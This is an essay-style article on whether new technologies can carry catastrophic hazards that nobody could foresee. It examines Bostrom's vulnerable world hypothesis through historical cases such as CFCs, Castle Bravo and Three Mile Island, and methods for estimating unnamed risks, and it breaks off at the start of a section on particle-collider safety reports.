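# Unforeseeable catastrophic risks from the spread of new technologies

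## What the argument claims

Unforeseeable catastrophic risk from technology is the possibility that an invention will cause global harm through a danger nobody had identified when people began using it. Smaller such surprises have happened many times. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerator coolants, and decades later scientists found that the gases had opened a hole in the ozone layer. Faber, Manstetten and Proops (1992) point out in *Humankind and the Environment* that people did not consider this effect at all when they first assessed the consequences of using CFCs.

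Some philosophers and scientists fear that a new technology could unexpectedly do far more harm than past ones have, and that this becomes more likely as more companies, laboratories and governments become able to build powerful technologies without permission. Critics answer that following this reasoning in the past would have stopped electricity, vaccines and much else. The dispute covers nuclear physics, chemistry and biology as well as computing.

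### The premises

The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some new technologies carry hidden hazards, meaning dangers that their developers have not identified when they build or use them.
2. A few of these hazards could cause a catastrophe.
3. Assessment beforehand will miss some of the hazards that could.
4. Each further independent team adds to the chance that somebody sets one off.
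5. So proliferation, the growth in the number of independent teams, raises the risk of catastrophe.

An independent team is a company, laboratory, state programme or other group that can go ahead without anyone else's consent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the threshold for a catastrophe at any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. Bostrom notes that this is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and that world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. The ozone hole was a disaster that fell short of this threshold.

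After CFCs, few people would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to support, both because no hidden hazard has yet done harm on that scale and because there is a natural objection to it. If matter allowed an easy route to catastrophe, the catastrophe would have happened by chance long ago and nobody would be here to discuss it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen considers this objection in the case of ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes ordinary water on contact. He replies that water molecules can be arranged in an exponentially large number of ways, and billions of years of random mixing have produced only a tiny fraction of them. A person who understands water well could look for the dangerous arrangement directly instead of searching at random.

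Nielsen does not think such an arrangement is likely to exist. His reply removes an argument against premise 2 but does not supply one for it. To support the premise, he warns against relying on expert common sense. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, but the bomb depended on physics that was almost entirely unsuspected a few decades earlier, and his experience with ordinary explosives gave him no feel for it.

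### Three senses of "unforeseeable"

People use the word for three different situations, and premise 3 looks much stronger or weaker depending on which they mean.

A harm may simply be *unforeseen*, meaning that nobody predicted it, though somebody could have. In the late 1990s, a German company engineered SDF20, a bacterium that turns crop waste into alcohol. Safety tests used sterile soil, so they could not show what the bacterium did to living soil. An ordinary experiment with potted wheat later revealed the effect.

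A harm is *unforeseeable in practice* if nobody could have predicted it with the knowledge and effort then available. In 1988 part of the fuselage of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 tore away over Hawaii, because the aluminium had fatigued in a way that neither the designers nor the regulators had reproduced in tests.

A harm is *unforeseeable in principle* if no possible inquiry beforehand could have revealed it. The usual candidates are harms from chaotic systems such as the weather, whose state many months ahead depends on details of the starting conditions that are too small to measure.

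Faber and his co-authors similarly distinguish reducible ignorance, which may be one person's or everyone's, from irreducible ignorance, which comes from chaotic systems and from the appearance of things that are new to the world.

Proponents need only the middle sense, that catastrophic hazards are *unforeseeable in practice*. If the hazards were merely unforeseen, a diligent team could look harder and then go ahead with its technology. The stronger claim that no inquiry could ever reveal a hazard is very hard to establish, and it adds nothing to the case because a team deciding this year can use only this year's knowledge.

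The sociologist John Downer has done most to show that harms of this middle kind exist. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he used the Aloha accident to argue that some failures are unavoidable. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) gives the general reasoning. Some accidents happen because people held a false belief about how a system works, and even the most careful beliefs about such systems contain some uncertainty. So some accidents must follow from beliefs that experts had good grounds to hold. Downer calls these epistemic accidents. Downer's two premises show only that such accidents can happen, so the argument also needs cases like Aloha to show that they do. He also counts SDF20 as an example, but this is more doubtful because researchers with ordinary equipment found the problem before anyone released the organism. All his cases are far below Bostrom's threshold, so to reach premise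 3 a proponent must add that assessors miss catastrophic hazards too. A critic can fairly object that people look harder where the stakes are higher.

A danger that is unforeseeable in practice can also become, over time, one that people have failed to foresee. Downer argues that the best seismology available when the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan was designed led engineers to underestimate the largest possible earthquake, and therefore the largest tsunami, so no analysis at the time of construction could have identified how the plant would fail. Seismology had advanced by the time the tsunami struck in 2011, and Downer concedes that the operators could arguably have known better by then.

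### Whose hazard it is

Premise 4 also obscures a distinction between kinds of hazard. Some hazards come from the technology itself and are the same whoever builds it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight. The first test would have ended life on Earth if the air could burn this way, whichever country ran it. The air could not, so more countries building the same bomb could not make it burn.

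Other hazards, those of execution, depend on how a particular team builds or runs a technology. Operators choose a site for each reactor and a height for each sea wall, and every new operator adds another chance that one of these choices will be wrong.

Premise 4 is close to obvious for hazards of execution. Bostrom observes that if each actor has some independent chance of taking a step alone, the chance that at least one of them takes it approaches one as the number of actors grows. The same holds for making a mistake. For hazards of the technology, extra teams add risk less directly. They bring the first trial forward, perhaps before anyone has finished checking, and they try variants, any of which may have its own hazard. They also make one team's restraint less effective. Bostrom grants that a more cautious developer could help against a hidden danger, but only if a rush of incautious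 ones does not follow. Where judgements differ, the boldest developer tends to decide for everyone, a pattern known as the unilateralist's curse.

### The urn

Bostrom compares inventing something to drawing a ball from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey (mildly harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it has no way to put a ball back.

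Bostrom illustrates the idea with an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But Szilard could not have known this at the time. Suppose a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Any capable science student could then have destroyed a city, and among many millions of people some would have done it. In Bostrom's terms nuclear weapons were a grey ball, but nobody could have known that before discovering the technology.

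The urn simplifies the argument it illustrates. In its simplest version, every colour comes as a complete surprise, so no one could choose which ball to leave alone. Bostrom therefore suggests giving the balls textures that offer some clue to their colour, and tying some of them together because one discovery leads to others. He also replaces the single careful hand with "a throng of scuffling prospectors" to represent the many teams at work. Even with these changes, a ball's colour doesn't depend on who holds it, so the urn covers hazards of the technology but leaves out hazards of execution, where a technology that is a white ball in one team's hands can do great damage in another's.

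### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Informally, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has by then "sufficiently" left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means reaching the threshold given above, which is well short of extinction.

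The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns.
- Limited capacity for global governance: no dependable mechanism exists for solving problems of coordination between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
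- Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely for their own advantage, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The remedies that interest Bostrom most, far stronger policing and far stronger global governance, answer to the first two items on this list.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets") a technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident when people discover and use it. The name refers to the possibility, which physicists consider negligible, that a physics experiment might convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. In Type-1 ("easy nukes") a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly use it. In Type-2a ("safe first strike") a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and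 have an incentive to do so. In Type-2b ("worse global warming") a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.

Only Type-0 is hidden by definition. Bostrom treats it as the limiting case of Type-1, one that requires no ill-intentioned people, just responsible ones who go ahead after ordinary scrutiny. He also requires that the developers would have proceeded even if they had all been able to coordinate, because they sincerely but wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. If a team has a specific doubt but continues because a rival might get there first, he classes the result as Type-2a.

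People can generally foresee the other types, though not always early. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that they might destroy each other. A Type-1 technology is dangerous because its users know what it does, but the discovery behind it may come without warning. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass murder, which would leave hours or days to react. A Type-2b problem can also go unnoticed for years. His example is an industrial gas, used much more widely than CFCs ever were, whose effect on the climate is severe but delayed.

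The numbered argument and the hypothesis are therefore separate claims, and a reader can accept either alone. The hypothesis could be true because of a Type-1 weapon that everybody fully understood, even if no technology had hidden hazards. The numbered argument could be sound even if the risk rose with each new team but catastrophe never came close to being "extremely likely". Bostrom does not try to prove the hypothesis. He calls its truth an open question and thinks only that, on present evidence, nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

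### The opposite view

Nielsen calls a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are "extremely unlikely" to attain capabilities "which make it near-inevitable that civilization will be extinguished", even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He wanted a position that was interesting in itself, with a continuum between it and Bostrom's, so he did not define it as the plain denial of Bostrom's. Both hypotheses can therefore be true. For example, a technology that was bound to kill a fifth of humanity but could not end civilisation would satisfy Bostrom's hypothesis without contradicting the Friendly World Hypothesis.

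Nielsen says he held the friendly view for most of his life without examining it, and that many enthusiasts for technology still treat it as too obvious to defend. His counterexample is an imaginary planet. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers flames, and its deserts are made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and would think the idea absurd. But anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand, and the burning metal would then take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide until the fire had spread across the planet. Nielsen admits he has done only basic checks of the chemistry. If the chemistry is right, the inhabitants live in a vulnerable world, though they have every apparent reason to think it friendly.

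No one can test in the ordinary way whether humanity is in the same position, because the two hypotheses concern all possible technologies, far more than people could ever explore. Nielsen notes that even if an invention did end civilisation, this would not show that the outcome had been near-inevitable. An invention's destructive power also depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous to a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire service. People can therefore only judge how plausible the hypotheses are, and Nielsen suspects that these judgements depend on people's training, since a security expert and an economist start from different intuitions about what may still be discovered.

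The worry that new technology could destroy society predates the term "vulnerable world hypothesis". Hansard (1945), the official record of the British Parliament, contains a speech that the philosopher Bertrand Russell made in the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima. Russell predicted that bombs would become cheaper and more destructive, and that someone would use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion by fusing hydrogen. He then asked whether it is "possible for a scientific society to continue to exist", or whether it must destroy itself. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describe the speech as arguably an early expression of the hypothesis, but note that Russell had only nuclear war in mind. He was also describing a danger that was already visible, and he thought the remedy was to abolish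 war.

Viscount Maugham, who spoke next, came closer to the subject of hidden hazards. He thought it impossible to protect the country against every future invention, because Parliament could deal only with the secrets it knew about. He was less worried about accidents. "You cannot make a bomb by mistake", he told the House. He was right in the sense he intended, but designers can still misjudge a bomb's power. The American Castle Bravo test in 1954 produced an explosion two and a half times as large as its designers had calculated.

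## How a danger stays hidden

Assessors can miss a hazard because their model leaves out a process, or because the harm appears decades later in another hemisphere. Components that work properly on their own can also interact harmfully, and technologies that are each tolerable can together create a danger that nobody assessed. In several of the best-documented cases, someone warned of the danger in time, so these cases are weaker evidence that some hazards could not have been found.

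### A process missing from the model

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The fuel was a lithium compound. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had predicted 6 that January, with a range of 4 to 8, according to *Operation Castle*, the Nuclear Weapon Archive's online history of the test series.

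Most histories blame lithium-7. Lithium has two stable forms, and when a neutron strikes the lighter one, lithium-6, it produces tritium, a kind of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7, which made up most of the fuel, as inert. But fast neutrons from fusion can also split lithium-7, producing tritium and a free neutron that can make more. On this account, the bomb held far more usable fuel than its designers had calculated.

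Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. An estimate of its tritium production published on the day of the test was about a seventh of the modern value, and Los Alamos had raised the figure more than sixfold by July. But when the laboratory recalculated the explosion with modern codes, lithium-7 made little difference to the yield. A physicist at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, ran separate codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and they think the real cause may never be fully understood. Outsiders can hardly repeat the calculation because the design is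 secret.

Bostrom also tells the lithium story. His argument still holds after the correction, because it depends only on the fact that skilled people calculated carefully and were wrong by a factor of more than two.

The designers made bad predictions for other tests in the series as well as Bravo. The Archive's figures for the five devices they assessed in January and later tested are below, in megatons.

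| Test | January prediction (range) | Range after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 1.5–15 | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 0.33–4 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 1–18 | 6.9 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 1–5 | 1.69 |

Four of the five yields fell outside the January ranges, three above and one below. After Bravo the designers widened the ranges, and three of the four remaining yields fell inside, even though nobody has settled what went wrong with Bravo. But a range of 1 to 18 megatons is too wide to help a planner much.

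Most of the harm came from fallout rather than from the surprising yield. *Castle Bravo*, an official history of the test (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), reports that the designers had in fact calculated 15 megatons as an upper limit and radioed it to the test site eleven days beforehand. William Ogle, who led the scientific group there, had set the distances for aircraft by assuming an even larger explosion, which may have saved their crews. The fallout reached inhabited atolls more than 100 miles away and overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom later died.

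When the planners predicted Bravo's fallout, they left out debris falling from the stratosphere. After Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, monitors could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris. The favoured explanation was that the cloud had carried the rest into the stratosphere, where fine particles would drift until they were harmless, much as dust from the Krakatoa eruption had done. The planners therefore counted only the debris below the stratosphere. They added safety margins by assuming that dangerous fallout would continue for twelve hours instead of six, including smaller particles than earlier studies had, and letting the contaminated area spread wider downwind. On these assumptions, the inhabited atolls would be safe.

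The planners had applied all these margins only to the debris they counted, and they had left out the part of the cloud that held most of the debris. Measurements from flights through similar clouds in 1956 showed that the top was five to ten times as radioactive as the stem. Material from the top of Bravo's cloud had come down on the atolls within hours.

Months before the test, Navy scientists had used a second method, scaling up the fallout pattern from a small 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada to the size of the Castle devices. Their map also wrongly showed the inhabited atolls well clear of danger. Planners had little confidence in such a large extrapolation, but it gave them no reason to re-examine the risk.

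Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled the Mike cloud, had noticed the danger. He reported in July 1953 that fallout might have come from the top of the cloud. The planners reasoned that particles from that height, falling at the normal rate of about 5,000 feet an hour, would take more than twelve hours to land, and by then would have scattered and lost much of their radioactivity. They therefore treated the possibility as having no practical importance.

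Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because a bomb of about 7 megatons later in the series produced a cloud almost as high. They also reject the Atomic Energy Commission chairman's statement to the press that the wind had shifted. The important winds differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, a normal error. The two historians worked for Los Alamos and a defence agency, so they might have favoured the forecasters, but photographs of the cloud and later measurements support their account. It does not answer another of the Archive's criticisms, that nobody evacuated the islanders as a precaution. An evacuation would have protected them wherever the debris fell.

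### Harm that appears late and far away

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, looked for something safer and settled on the compounds now known as CFCs. They did not burn and were barely toxic, which he demonstrated to chemists in 1930 by inhaling the vapour and using it to blow out a candle. CFCs passed the tests that people then thought important. But the chemical stability that made them safe in a kitchen also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere would break them down.

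The chemist James Lovelock found traces of them all over the Atlantic in the early 1970s. He and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. The following year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California at Irvine, worked out where the gases finally went. Over years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

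- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from ozone, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and emerges unchanged. By repeating this cycle, one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls that he sent a preprint of the first paper to Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist in Stockholm, who invited him to lecture on the problem. Rowland and Crutzen later shared the Nobel Prize with Mario Molina, Rowland's co-author.

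By 1974 chemists had been warned about ozone loss and knew how it could happen, but they expected it to be slow and moderate. In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring. *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995* (1997), the record of a talk by Crutzen, ranks the collapse among the greatest surprises in the history of the field.

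The models had left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles. In winter the air over Antarctica is cut off from milder air and falls below −80°C. The Nobel Prize organisation explains that clouds then form in the stratosphere, and that reactions on their particles free large amounts of chlorine and bromine, which destroy ozone when sunlight returns. Molina noted in *Polar Ozone Depletion (Nobel Lecture)* (1996) that the gases responsible came mostly from the Northern Hemisphere. Inspecting factories there would not have revealed these reactions.

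In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) considered what would have happened if industry had made its products with bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds. Atom for atom, bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine, and it does not need polar clouds to do so. Crutzen thought the ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists had the knowledge or instruments to identify the cause. Nobody had considered the question before 1974, and he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

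This may be the closest the historical record comes to Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability, where a technology carries a hidden risk and people cause devastation by accident. But the case is hypothetical, and Crutzen did not estimate how many people would have died. Luck may also have played a smaller part than he suggests, because bromine is much scarcer than chlorine, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to prefer chlorine whatever they knew about ozone.

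### Parts that combine badly

Engineers sometimes understand each part of a system well and still cannot foresee how the parts will interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), starting from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

That morning the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started as designed, but workers had left two valves shut after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed afterward, but it stuck open. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water was escaping, but one gauge suggested that the system held too much, so the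 operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted.

None of these faults would have done much damage alone. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, where each event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called them normal accidents because they follow from the nature of the system rather than from unusual carelessness.

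Testing does not reveal every dangerous combination of failures, because there are too many to try. A plant with only 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and more than 166 million possible sets of three. Engineers can rule out most of these by inspection, but they have to guess which ones deserve attention.

What Downer calls an epistemic accident can result from a single false belief about one part, whereas a normal accident can happen even when every belief about the parts is true. The makers of the Aloha aircraft, for example, expected any tear in the fuselage to stop at the next reinforcing strap and open a small flap, which would let the pressure out safely. They had not allowed for tiny cracks at many neighbouring rivets joining up. When that happened, about 18 feet of the roof came away.

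Downer argues that investigators learn little from a normal accident, because the exact combination of events behind it will probably never recur. But the false belief behind an epistemic accident will keep causing accidents in every machine built on it until somebody corrects it. He expects such beliefs to be most common in highly innovative designs, so epistemic accidents are more relevant than normal ones to an argument about new technology.

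Both examples have a weakness. In 1977 the same type of relief valve had stuck open at another American reactor, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to send out new instructions, but it had not done so when Three Mile Island failed a year later. In the Aloha case, official investigators mainly blamed the airline's maintenance programme, which had failed to find the damage. Downer can reply that the design was supposed to survive a crack that inspectors missed, and at Aloha it did not. Perrow has a weaker reply, because someone had identified almost the exact sequence that he presents as beyond anyone's foresight.

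### Tolerable technologies that add up

There may also be no single technology to blame. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim (2020) suggests that technological development may make civilisation complex in a way that leaves it fragile, so that a failure in one place could bring down much of the rest. He treats this as one way Bostrom's hypothesis could be true, but it doesn't require a black ball. Each invention could pass a fair assessment, because the danger lies in how much people depend on all of them at once.

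Solar storms are an example. In September 1859 the largest storm on record disrupted telegraph lines and gave some operators electric shocks, but most people noticed only the lights in the sky. In March 1989 a weaker storm induced currents in Quebec's long transmission lines. Protective equipment tripped, the grid collapsed within about ninety seconds, and six million people lost power for some nine hours. The weaker storm did more harm because people had come to rely for heating, water, hospitals and food storage on a system that a storm could shut down. Nobody who approved one of those connections had to consider how much depended on the system in total. Satellite navigation and electronic payment have since added to people's dependence on systems that a storm can disrupt.

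Bostrom describes a related pattern in which the harm itself accumulates. He imagines a world where the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is, so that the Earth warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He adds that this might happen in two phases, with the gases building up for a long time without much visible effect before temperatures shoot up. People in the first phase would have years of data suggesting that their emissions were harmless.

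There is less evidence for Manheim's hypothesis than for the other three patterns. Blackouts have ended in hours or days, and large networks also protect people, as when imported grain makes up for a failed harvest. Nobody has shown whether this protection grows as fast as the dependence. But anyone who looks can see each dependency, so the hazard stays hidden mainly because nobody is responsible for working out the total.

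### A danger that people foresaw

People do notice some strange dangers. In 1942, Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion could set off fusion in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to tell his superior and order calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed this.

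In 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A fire in the air could sustain itself and spread only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released more energy than the hot gas lost as radiation. The three physicists made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the losses were greater at every temperature. They nonetheless called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

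Teller could see the danger because physicists had recently worked out how fusion powers the stars, which made it natural to ask whether a bomb might start fusion in the air. The question was precise enough to answer with a calculation. Physicists have since made similar checks before starting new particle colliders. People had no such starting point for CFCs in 1928, because no theory connected refrigerators with the stratosphere.

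But a calculation can be wrong if the physics behind it is wrong or incomplete. Bostrom calls it lucky that the scientists got the Castle Bravo calculation wrong and not the one about igniting the atmosphere. He also asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition and another ten years of study could have settled the matter. The scientists might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

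In 1953, before the Castle tests, Commander Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, warned that large explosions could seed typhoons. Plank replied that he had watched both of the 1952 explosions from the air and seen no effect on the weather. General Percy Clarkson, the commander, withdrew Pate's report that December, and a study during the 1954 tests found no significant change in the weather. Pate was also among the strongest believers in the theory that the stratosphere would trap the debris. He had even recommended relaxing the rule that the high winds must blow away from inhabited islands, but his superiors refused. Plank was right about both the typhoons and the debris and Pate was wrong, but in 1953 nobody had an easy way to tell which man to believe.

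### Whether anyone could have known

Some thinkers claim that people cannot foresee the consequences of new knowledge even in principle, which is more than these cases can support. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but that nobody can use scientific methods to predict future discoveries, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge.

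The argument is sound, but it does not show that hazards are unforeseeable in principle. Popper aimed it at theories of history, and he accepted that people can predict what will follow if someone takes a particular action. A safety assessment is a prediction of this kind. His argument shows that an assessor cannot use knowledge that does not yet exist, but the assessor can sometimes obtain that knowledge before the technology spreads. If Midgley's company had somehow thought to ask where its gases went, it could have paid for research to find out.

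Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand has a similar limit. The chemistry that would reveal the danger would also make the fire trivial to start, but a chemist who happened to light the first few grains in a sealed vessel would learn about the danger safely. The same experiment outdoors would destroy the planet, and nobody could have known beforehand that it mattered where the experiment was done.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of research into a decade, and they ask the reader to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving between 1925 and 1935. They say many of the resulting challenges were "not even close to foreseeable", even for someone trying hard. They think technologies nobody has yet imagined may outnumber those on their list of coming challenges, and that new concepts are even harder to predict than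 new machines.

Their point about concepts fits the CFC case well. Their list of the century's advances includes a better understanding of environmental damage, and without that understanding nobody was looking for this kind of harm. Their broader claim, however, relies on the reader's sense of the period rather than a count of what people foresaw. The atomic bomb is also on their list, but H. G. Wells had described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. He got the physics wrong, but he saw that such weapons could destroy cities and that governments might not control them.

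The main evidence on the other side comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) and its second volume (2013), which collect histories of substances and practices that caused harm. In most of them, somebody had given a credible warning years or decades before governments acted. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported on the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last major uses a century later. The second volume covers leaded petrol, which Midgley had also developed. Experts pointed out its danger almost at once, whereas nobody suspected the other hazard he created for over forty years. Workers making the petrol additive died in 1924, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned the next year that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Countries went on selling leaded petrol for the rest of the century.

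These histories show that people often ignore warnings, though they make the warnings look clearer than they were, because the reader already knows which ones proved right. They cannot show how often a hazard comes without warning, because a collection of early warnings will contain few such cases. Pate's typhoons, for example, would not appear in one. The agency recognises true ignorance as a separate category, and its first example is the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer before 1974.

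The danger CFCs posed to the ozone layer in 1928 is the clearest unforeseeable case here. Nobody had yet explained how ozone forms in the stratosphere, and no instrument could have detected CFCs in the open air. By the early 1970s the necessary chemistry and instruments existed, and from 1974 anyone who kept making or using CFCs as before was discounting a published warning. The Antarctic ozone hole falls between foreseeable and unforeseeable, because chemists did not foresee it but could have studied reactions on cloud particles sooner.

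Leaded petrol and Three Mile Island were failures to heed a warning. Castle Bravo's fallout is closer to these than its reputation suggests, although the planners set the warning aside for a reason that seemed good at the time. The cause of its excess yield is unknown, so it cannot be classed. Aloha is the most disputed case, because better inspection might have caught the cracks but could not have shown that the design would fail to contain them.

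All of these hazards were foreseeable in principle, and only the danger from CFCs, in their early years, was plainly unforeseeable in practice. History therefore gives less support to Premise 3, that assessment will miss some catastrophic hazards, than proponents often imply. But if Crutzen was right about bromine, CFCs were also the hazard that could most easily have become a catastrophe.

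## Estimating a risk that nobody can name

If assessment misses some hazards, anyone deciding whether to go ahead with a technology needs some idea of how likely a missed hazard is. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, because nobody can count hazards that haven't been found. People have tried to estimate it indirectly from how often safety arguments turn out to be wrong, how many trials have passed without a catastrophe, what experts think, or what insurers charge. Particle colliders are the best-developed case, because critics named a few specific disasters and physicists published detailed arguments that none of them would happen.

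### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance only if the report's reasoning is sound. A decision-maker also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A is the statement that the argument is sound, and P(X|A), the figure in the report, is the chance of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The term for a sound argument is then just under one in a billion, and the term for a flawed one is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the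 total.

One in 1,000 probably understates the chance that the report is flawed. Medical journals formally retract about six papers in 100,000, but Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals also fail to retract many flawed papers. A separate check of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results, though most came from rounding and copying.

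A flaw can lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the arithmetic. When Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody knew about when he began. Ord and colleagues use the Castle Bravo nuclear test as their example of a bad model, although they give the lithium explanation that Los Alamos physicists now reject. An arithmetic mistake destroyed a NASA spacecraft in 1999, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

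Critics can object that a flawed report might just as well have overstated the danger as understated it. That is true of most risks, but when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. Critics can also object that applying the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with catastrophe, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to cause one as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out.

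They also apply the formula to their own method. If there were a 90 per cent chance that their method was wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

The weak point in this calculation is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. An argument can be wrong while its conclusion is right, and usually nobody knows how often that happens. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. In the worked example, lowering that value from one in 1,000 to one in a million would bring the total risk back down to about two in a billion.

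### The collider reports

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a strangelet that converted the planet into strange matter. Others worried about vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a state of lower energy and a bubble of the new state spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which four physicists wrote before the collider started, examined all three scenarios and found no reason to delay.

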